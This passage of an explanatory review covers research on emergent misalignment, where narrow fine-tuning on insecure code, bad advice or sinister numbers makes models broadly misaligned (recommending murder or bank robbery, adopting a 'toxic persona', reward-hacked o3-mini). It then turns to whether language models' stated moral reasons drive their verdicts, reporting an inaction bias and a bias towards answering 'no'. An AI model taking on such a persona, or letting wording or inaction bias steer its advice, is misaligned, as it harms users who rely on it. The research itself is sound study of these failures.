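The researchers had an unmodified GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for agreement with human values and once for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. By this measure, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of only 6 per cent on a longer list of 48 questions fixed in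 advance.

The effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, at about 50 per cent, and almost absent in the small GPT-4o-mini. It also increased when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, which made the questions more like the training examples.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or cut-off, and that the score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A difference between 0 and 20 per cent on the same questions with the same judge is harder to attribute to these problems, especially when some of the answers recommend murder.

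### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other models for comparison. Models trained on secure code did not show the broad change. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which shows that the insecure code had done more than stop the model from refusing.

For a study of induction, the most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for code with security flaws, for instance for a class on computer security. The model learned to produce the same replies, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot have caused it. The best current explanation, according to the article's supplement, is that the model infers a malicious intention behind the training examples and generalises it to other situations.

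Bayes' rule, which Tenenbaum applied to the number game, shows why the request could matter so much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malicious assistant plants a flaw in 90 per cent of its code, while a well-meaning but fallible one makes such a mistake in 10 per cent. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 9, and ten of them multiply the odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants might supply it 90 per cent of the time. Flawed replies then leave the odds unchanged, so even 6,000 of them are no evidence of malice.

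Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar effect, because it strengthens whatever makes the training replies more probable. The calculation also omits the possibility that the assistant is malicious only when it writes code. That would fit the examples just as well as general malice, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the narrow kind.

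A referee for *Nature* was not convinced by the appeal to perceived intent. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the referee suggests that mentioning a class may simply be a strong benign cue that overrides what the model would otherwise have learned. In reply, Betley and colleagues cited later results on other training data and on the models' internal activity, but neither set of results tests this suggestion directly.

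Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) come closer to a test in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples and then tested it without the instruction. Although the instruction was not benign, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without it. Telling the model only that it writes code for users did not help.

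This result fits the calculation, because even a well-meaning assistant might write bad code if its instructions told it to be evil. The instruction explains the flaws, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation and think the security class request works in the same way. If so, the request may work simply by making the code unsurprising, whether or not the model concluded that the class made the code harmless.

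Inoculation does not remove the problem entirely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models gave misaligned answers again when prompts told them they write insecure code. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues observed similar patterns in models trained on the security-class data, so those models may have learned to behave badly only in certain contexts.

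The comparison also failed in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on both sets of code. The versions trained on undisclosed flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the security-class data. The rates are so low that the reversal may not mean much, but it suggests that sensitivity to intent, like misalignment itself, is clearer in larger models.

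### Bad advice, sinister numbers and odd tastes

Other researchers soon produced the effect with harmful advice instead of code. The reply to the referees quotes these rates of misaligned answers from a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues:

| Subject of the harmful advice | Qwen3-32B (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18 | 48 |
| Law | 5 | 40 |
| Security | 14 | 51 |

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced broad misalignment by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

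Betley and colleagues even found misalignment after training a model on lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. Then they deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The misalignment was strongest when they formatted the test questions like the sequences. Sequences from a model without the evil instruction had little or no effect.

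Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also gave some misaligned answers, while models trained on popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the model treats the odd tastes as a sign of malice. If they are right, the model has learned something like a prejudice against eccentric people, since unusual taste is not evidence of bad character.

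Nearly all of these datasets came from language models. Results with human-written text are weaker. Wang and colleagues found that training on it caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So it is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning would cause the effect by accident.

### A character that was already there

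According to the leading explanation, a language model learns to represent many types of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad replies strengthens one of them. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a representation of such a character inside GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then added each feature to the original model's activity and checked whether the model's answers became misaligned.

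The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other effective features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The proposed explanation is that a toxic or sarcastic character makes the bad training replies more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, which then affects the model's answers on every subject.

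In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini using a grading program that gave it higher scores for wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though it was given no bad replies to imitate. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

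Nadaf tested more directly whether the representation exists before fine-tuning. He had the Qwen model process the same text twice, first with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless, then with one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the text was the same, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale where random directions would score about 0.0008.

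Nadaf then blocked this part of the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from one researcher and one model. Blocking the identified part also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show that a model could learn the narrow lesson without the broad one.

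The characters probably come from stories, at least in part. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four freely downloadable models, then searched a million web documents for texts that activated those features. The researchers found recurring narratives about villains, domination and deliberate harm.

### Rival explanations

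Narrow fine-tuning can cause misalignment even in models that never had the training that makes a model well behaved. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that fine-tuning wears that training away, which cannot explain these cases. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen that had learned only to predict text, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after insecure code but not after secure code. Because this model answered every question with code, the researchers had to present the questions as programming tasks. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version of GPT-4o that could hold a conversation but had no safety training, and it also became misaligned.

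Erosion may still contribute in models that do have such training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) points out that erosion and a strengthened character would look the same in a model's behaviour, although they involve different internal changes. It also reports that the breadth of the misalignment depends on the fine-tuning method.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. In its tests, models from four families played various characters and answered a questionnaire about moral values, before and after training on insecure code. On this account, the training makes the model's whole repertoire of characters poorer, rather than simply switching the model to a villain.

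*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* explores the simpler idea that the model may already represent the training examples and the harmful answers in similar ways. The lesson would then seem narrow only to people, who put faulty code and murderous advice in different categories. This is compatible with the account based on characters, since the two could be similar because the same type of author would write both.

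### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully undoing the training to write insecure code.

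*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the speed of such recoveries. The paper also found that models recovered after a few good examples, but traced this largely to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and realign them. A quick recovery may therefore depend on a superficial feature of the data, like the shortcuts that solved some grid puzzles. Since inoculated models can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt mentions insecure code, a good score after retraining does not show that the problem has gone.

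### Judging character from a few acts

People also infer character from a few acts. If a mechanic secretly leaves a customer's brakes loose, the customer will probably not trust him to look after her children, even though childcare has nothing to do with cars. If he loosens the brakes of a training car so that apprentices can find the fault, nobody thinks worse of him. He does the same thing to the brakes in both cases, but only the first suggests bad character. GPT-4o's training seems to have been sensitive to the same difference.

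But the customer who finds the loose brakes has learned about somebody else, so she thinks less of the mechanic but behaves as she did before. GPT-4o itself began to behave like the sort of assistant that would have written the insecure code.

A language model can also take in examples of bad character without adopting it. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains did not reliably make them misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. Perhaps the documents affected the models roughly as a crime novel affects its reader, while the pairs taught them how to answer. Training on the pairs may be more like taking a job that requires small deceptions and becoming less honest at home. But a person can notice what the job is doing to her and resign, while a model has no say in what its developers train it on.

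### Predicting the moral lesson

The supplement states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour. A developer could have read all 6,000 examples, correctly described them as faulty code, and still not have expected the model to recommend murder. To predict that, she would have needed to know which other behaviour the model treats as similar to writing faulty code. The same problem could affect well-meant training, since examples in which an assistant reports a user's fraud might teach the model either honesty or a general suspicion of users.

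A model's internal activity may help researchers predict misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded how models responded internally to the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from this how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, even though the usual test still detected no misalignment. Both methods look promising, but they require test questions or features for the kind of harm being predicted, so they are less useful to a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

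### Does the model recognise the change?

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than they did before fine-tuning, and rate themselves as less harmful again after further training has realigned them. The researchers did not show the models any examples of their own behaviour, so the models could not have based the ratings on reading their earlier answers.

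This result is useful, but it may not involve self-monitoring. A model that has taken on a villain's manner may call itself harmful because a villain would say that, which is also why it recommends hiring a hitman. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model whose conduct doesn't match its character, such as one that talks like a villain but gives sound advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the character-based account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it explains all of the model's behaviour. So a model might accurately report one kind of harm and miss another.

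Metacognition involves both monitoring and control, and an accurate self-rating shows only monitoring. The models that rated themselves as harmful were still misaligned, and their behaviour changed only after the researchers trained them further.

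## Language models on moral dilemmas: do the stated reasons do any work?

Delphi gave short verdicts such as "it's rude", without reasons. A present-day language model asked the same question will usually add several paragraphs about duties, consequences and the feelings of the people involved. If these reasons lead to the verdict, a user can look for a weak step and predict roughly what the model will advise in the next case. They are much less useful if the model would have given the same verdict without them.

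A single answer, however well it reads, can't show whether a model's stated reasons affected its verdict. Researchers can test this by changing the question. If the verdict depends on the stated reasons, it should stay the same when researchers change something irrelevant, such as the wording, and it should usually change when they remove the fact those reasons rely on.

### One dilemma in two wordings

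Suppose a nurse called Ana notices that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient is fine and nobody else knows. Ana can report the error or keep it to herself. A researcher puts this choice to a model as a yes-or-no question, worded two ways, and asks each version 100 times. The researcher explains to the model that "no" means recommending the other option. The numbers are invented.

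| Question | Yes | No | Advice to report the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Ana report the error? | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Should Ana keep the error to herself? | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The facts and the options are the same in both rows, so the gap of 30 percentage points comes from the wording. If the model's tendency to answer "no" is equally strong in both, then without that tendency it would advise reporting about 55 per cent of the time. A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that the model leans towards silence, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite.

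This test can be scored without knowing the right answers. However the researcher pairs the answers, at least 30 of the 100 pairs will contain two noes, which contradict each other. If each dilemma has a right answer, each of those pairs includes a wrong one, so at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong. Without the explanation about "no", a model that found both options acceptable could answer "no" twice without contradicting itself. A model can still pass the test by giving the same bad advice every time.

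The researcher can also change the case slightly. Suppose the hospital's computer will report the error automatically unless Ana cancels the report, so that she now reports it by doing nothing. A model biased toward inaction will tend to advise silence in the original case and reporting in this one. Many people think that doing something and letting it happen can differ morally, so the two answers don't plainly contradict each other, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter here.

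### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People often prefer inaction in hard cases, which psychologists call omission bias, and the models preferred it more strongly.

In a further study, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice depended on how the question was worded. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the gaps for four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The researchers don't regard the small human gap as a systematic bias. The bias towards "no" therefore seems particular to the models, whereas they share the other bias with people, in a stronger form.

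Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. They suggest that the intuitions of developers and ordinary users may be a poor guide for this training. People who rate chatbot answers may well tend to reward caution. But fine-tuning need not have this effect, since GPT-4o did not show the "no" bias in the preprint of *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models in these studies, such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, are also old now, so the gaps may differ in size in current systems.

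Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive even to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier studies' conclusions about models' moral preferences are untenable, because the studies did not separate those preferences from the effects of how they presented the options.

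Such results count against the reasons a model gives for its advice. If it advises Ana to report the error, its stated reason will probably be patient safety, and if it advises silence, the reason may be loyalty or the lack of harm. Either explanation may sound sensible, but neither will include the wording of the question, even when the wording changed the advice.

### Six languages

Translating a question changes its wording more drastically. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave moral questions in six languages to 13 downloadable models. For one set of dilemmas, they scored the models against the majority judgement of each language's speakers. With 1 as perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Even on a set of questions that originated in Chinese, the models did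 slightly better in English than in Chinese, and best in Russian.

The researchers then examined the reasons that the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its verdicts. They had another language model sort the reasons by ethical theory, and an expert who checked 40 explanations mostly agreed with it. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, was the most common theory in five of the languages. The exception was Hindi, with more appeals to duties and rules (deontology). The explanations also went through similar stages in every language.

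Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' verdicts differ between languages much more than their reasoning does. The study is better evidence that like cases get different verdicts than that the reasons have no effect. One might expect reasons and verdicts to vary together if the reasons led to the verdicts, but the categories of reasoning are broad, and two utilitarians can easily disagree about whether reporting the error would do more good than harm. Hindi, where the models agreed least with people, also had the most unusual reasons. Low scores in Hindi and Arabic may partly reflect a weaker grasp of those languages rather than a different moral outlook.

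It also gives some evidence about where the explanations come from. The researchers searched the training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B, for passages matching its English answers. Only about 3 per cent of the text in those answers matched word for word, so the model had mostly composed its explanations rather than copied them.

### The language of the highest stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development in six stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. People at the first two stages think about punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4 they appeal to other people's expectations, laws and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

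In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, a broken promise and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. A language model acting as judge then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage. The human figures are rough estimates from earlier research.

| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers (%) | People (%) |
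|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 5 |
| 2 | 1 | about 10 |
| 3 | 3 | about 15 |
| 4 | 10 | about 50 |
| 5 | 55 | about 15 |
| 6 | 31 | about 5 |

The models' average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, whereas people tend to reason at different stages in different kinds of dilemma. The prompt also made little difference, whether it asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or the opinion of a moral philosopher. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17.

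Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesise that training which rewards answers people find ethically appropriate teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning it normally expresses. They call this a correlational inference because they did not vary the training or look inside the models. They also admit that it may be circular, since Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to say. The judges are language models with similar training, so they may overrate answers that use this language, although three different judges gave similar averages.

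Models' high scores on Kohlberg's stages seem, on their own, weak evidence that their stated reasons don't affect their judgements. Children reach the later stages only after years of development, if at all, but a model trained on the writings of philosophers need not start with fear of punishment. Two stage 5 answers may also have little in common, since one might reasonably appeal to a patient's right to the truth and the other, in a different case, to a starving person's right to food.

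For most models, the stage of the reasons fitted the recommended action fairly well. But some models regularly gave reasons at stage 5 or 6 for actions that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. This mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

If a model's stated reasons appeal to universal rights but its recommendation is whatever the neighbours would approve of, the reasons probably didn't produce the recommendation. However, it is difficult to assign an action to one of Kohlberg's stages, because someone can defend either choice at any stage. Kohlberg scored people's reasons for this reason. Heinz, for example, might decide not to steal the drug because he is afraid of prison or because he respects the pharmacist's rights. A mismatch is clear only when the reasons support the other action.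 Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action that the argument supports.

### Ethical theories that change between steps

A model's reasons may also fail to form a single argument. For example, its reasoning might start from a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secret, turn to what an honest doctor would do, and end by weighing harms and benefits. To find out how common this is, Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 situations in four steps. Another model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories.

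The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only 16 to 18 per cent of the answers kept the same leading theory throughout. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, perhaps because that step's prompt asked them to consider several perspectives. But the leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so many of the switches may have been small changes of emphasis.

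Switching between theories is not necessarily a fault either. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues compared the answers six OpenAI models gave when they could draw on any theory with those they gave when restricted to one.

| Accuracy (%) | Any theory | One fixed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in set steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| Free-form answer | 53.8 | 54.0 |

The models did best when they reasoned in steps and could mix theories. People often think this way too, and it is not incoherent to consider both a patient's trust and the danger to others. Human raters gave answers that switched theories and answers that didn't the same average coherence score, about 81 out of 100. But the raters may not have noticed the switches, or the single score they gave may have been too crude to reflect them.

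The researchers also tested how easily they could change the models' verdicts. They chose 20 answers that kept to one theory and 20 that switched theories, and tried three ways of changing each verdict. The table shows how often the model reported changing its verdict at least partly.

| Attempt at persuasion | One theory throughout (%) | Switching theories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New argument about consequences | 40 | 80 |
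| Appeal to authority | 95 | 100 |
| Emotional manipulation | 70 | 85 |

Answers that kept to one theory were less likely to change in response to the argument about consequences. This is some evidence that a consistent line of reasoning supports a verdict, although each percentage comes from only 20 attempts. More worryingly, an appeal to authority changed the verdict almost every time, more often than an argument did.

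### Reasons before verdicts

Another way to find out whether reasons matter is to compare answers with and without them. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested 12 freely downloadable models on four sets of moral questions, asking either for a verdict alone or for reasons followed by a verdict. Writing reasons first raised the average accuracy of every family of models. Prompts that also told the model how to reason, for instance by starting from basic principles or considering particular values, helped more.

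Reasons that a model writes before its verdict can therefore affect the verdict. This is expected, because each new word depends on the text so far. Reasons written after the verdict can't affect it. But the comparison doesn't show that the verdict follows from the content of the reasons, since any extra text might improve accuracy by bringing up relevant facts. Accuracy here means agreement with the people who labelled the questions.

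More general research suggests that a model's stated reasons may not explain its answer. Kasat and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had determined their answers, and a 2025 Anthropic study that found the same problem in reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The stated rules in the grid puzzles were more reliable because they usually matched the answers, but they often weren't the rules the puzzles were meant to teach.

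### The case for the models

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the sceptics have underestimated the models, partly because of unfair tests. They distinguish four abilities: noticing the morally relevant facts, seeing which considerations those facts support, weighing the considerations against each other, and recommending an action that fits the result.

One study reanalysed MoReBench, a test of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a marking scheme written by philosophers. Each scheme lists 10 to 30 weighted points that a good analysis should include, and an automated judge decides which of them a model's answer contains. Leading models had scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

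The first objection is that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote essays, which normally develop one line of thought and leave some things out. No philosopher wrote an essay for comparison, so nobody knows whether 60 per cent is a good score by human standards. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too, and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes covered. These are five of the seven models they tested on 100 dilemmas.

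| | Score for the model's essay (%) | Coverage by the model's own scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models' schemes also contained points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's scheme and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They chose dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, so the ratio may be higher for other dilemmas. The models' extra points were often about practical steps, connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, or separating facts from assumptions. Models and philosophers mentioned consequences about equally often, and the philosophers more often mentioned general duties and effects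 on institutions.

The second objection is to the wording of the philosophers' schemes, in which some points required an answer to do two things at once or to express an idea in a particular way. Under MoReBench's own instructions, each point should be something most good answers would include, but Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 per cent of the points were not. After they had these points rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

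The argument about different tasks is convincing, and it removes much of the original reason for thinking that models overlook moral considerations. The new figures are harder to interpret, because the schemes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered almost as much as those from Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the philosophers' points may be fairly obvious, or the judge may match points too loosely when it compares two lists. One could test the judge by having it compare schemes written for different dilemmas.

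Language models also did much of the marking. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique to one side, and its own schemes did best, with more than four unique points for every one in the philosophers' schemes. It also proposed the rewritten points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. Both models were among those being scored, but the rewriting raised every model's score by a similar amount, so it doesn't seem to have favoured these two in particular.

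Zhu and Lazar say their method can't check whether a recommendation fits the reasoning, and their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons. They also accept that a model may write a good marking scheme and still do badly in a messier situation, where it has to work out for itself what matters. They cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

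The optimists and the sceptics are therefore less opposed than they seem, because a model can identify the relevant considerations without basing its verdict on them. It might list every consideration in Ana's case, including the colleague's career and the safety of future patients, and still change its advice when the question is reversed.

### What ratings of moral advice measure

Ordinary readers think highly of models' moral advice. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, which found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes an earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which people rated an AI's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy, intelligent and rational than those written by people. Participants could tell which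 answers came from the AI about 80 per cent of the time, mostly from their length and word choice, so they didn't prefer the AI's answers only because they mistook them for human ones.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests of moral competence. But according to Zhu and Lazar, it too found that models' reasoning was judged to be at a human level or better under favourable conditions. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further, saying that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

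These ratings are evidence that the advice is clear, considerate and free of glaring mistakes. That has some value, since a friend's advice often has none of these qualities. Good ratings from people who know a lot about ethics would rule out more faults.

But a person who rates one answer at a time can't tell whether the model would have said the opposite if the question had been worded differently. Suppose one group reads a thoughtful explanation of why Ana should report the error and another reads an equally thoughtful explanation of why she shouldn't. Both groups might give the model top marks, although it contradicted itself. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers behind the "no" bias study, warns people not to rely uncritically on such advice even though it can look compelling.

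People may not pay much attention to a model's reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment in which people followed the chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it gave no reasons. The same was true when the researchers said the advice came from a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, how often people take a model's advice is a poor measure of how good its reasons are.

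### Right verdicts and the right reasons

In 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating the moral competence of language models. They apply the distinction between performance and competence, familiar from the grid puzzles, to ethics. A model performs well if its verdicts are acceptable, but it is competent only if it reaches them because of the considerations that make them right.

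According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, current tests do not prove competence, and the roadmap sets out how to build tests that could. May and his co-authors argue that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale. One use they have in mind is deciding who should receive an organ transplant. No test could include every patient such a system might assess. If the system ranked the test patients correctly through a shortcut, such as favouring those with longer medical notes, it might fail when a hospital kept its records differently.

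*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, makes the related complaint that existing tests focus too much on whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared cases. Asking for reasons as well is a start, but a model may have learned only what good reasons sound like. Tests are more informative when they change a case and compare the model's verdicts and reasons before and after. Delphi's developers did this for verdicts alone, adding details such as saving a child to the case of killing a bear.

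A researcher could combine several such changes in Ana's dilemma. Swapping the two wordings should not change the advice. Suppose the model then advises silence on the grounds that nobody was hurt. If the researcher adds that the patient was harmed, the advice should change, or at least become less firm. If the model still advises silence but gives another reason, such as loyalty to a colleague, the lack of harm probably did not determine its original advice. One such result would not prove much, since several good reasons can support the same advice. But if the model kept giving new reasons as the researcher removed each old one, its explanations would be of little use for predicting what it would advise next.

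## Must a trustworthy moral judge check its own conclusions?

If a model defends the same advice with a new reason each time the old one fails, it has not tested the advice. Many people would refuse to trust such a system on ethical questions. Their argument has five steps:

1. Induction and analogy sometimes lead to false conclusions, even from good examples.
2. In science and engineering, the world exposes many of these mistakes.
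3. Ethics has no agreed answer key, so nothing comparable exposes moral mistakes.
4. Moral mistakes therefore have to be corrected by reflection.
5. So nobody should trust a system on ethical questions unless it reflects on its own conclusions.

Few people would deny that induction and analogy can mislead. The shortcuts in the grid puzzles were failures of induction, and the picture of electrons circling a nucleus was a failed analogy. The other four steps are more doubtful.

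### What the world corrects

Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, describes how researchers can check a genetics program against facts about the world. When a cell copies a gene, it begins at a particular place in the DNA. Researchers train a program on labelled stretches of DNA to find such places, then compare its answers with the labels on stretches they held back. Biologists also know independently that these places tend to lie near certain sequences, so they can see whether the program has picked up the same connection.

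Even in science, correcting a mistake takes some thought. When a bridge collapses, engineers have to work out whether the steel, the calculations or the wind forecast was at fault, but nobody disputes that it collapsed.

Observation can correct some moral conclusions too, because many of them depend on facts. A father who beats his son to make him honest may find that the boy becomes a better liar. But if the father says the boy deserved the beating anyway, no observation will refute him. The boy's protests are evidence that he suffers and objects, but the father still has to decide how much that counts.

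American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dispute over it shows how much can remain open when the facts are known. As Ratti recounts, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the program was more likely to rate black defendants as high risk by mistake. Its maker replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. Both claims can be true, as these invented figures show.

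| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 people, 30 of whom reoffend | 25 people, 15 of whom reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 50 people, 10 of whom reoffend | 75 people, 15 of whom reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

In both groups, 60 per cent of the people with a high rating reoffend and 20 per cent of those with a low one, so a rating means the same for everyone. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as those in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't be fair in both ways. A court can get every number in the table by waiting to see who reoffends, but it can't learn from them which kind of fairness it owes defendants.

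So ethics has a partial answer key. People agree on the answers to some cases, and observation can correct the factual part of many others. Answers are missing mainly where people agree on the facts but disagree about how much each consideration counts.

### Would a good record be enough?

Some philosophers would reject the argument's conclusion even if they accepted everything before it. Reliabilists, of whom Alvin Goldman is the best known, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A small child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in thinking there is one, although she has never reflected on her eyesight. Philosophers also cite people who sort day-old chicks by sex and supposedly can't explain how. If nearly all their answers turn out to be right, a farmer has good reason to trust them.

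By this standard, a moral judge doesn't need to check its verdicts, as long as most of them are true. This seems a good reply to anyone who values reflection for its own sake. But the farmer knows how often the sorters are right because the chicks grow up, and it is much harder to say what a comparable record would be in ethics.

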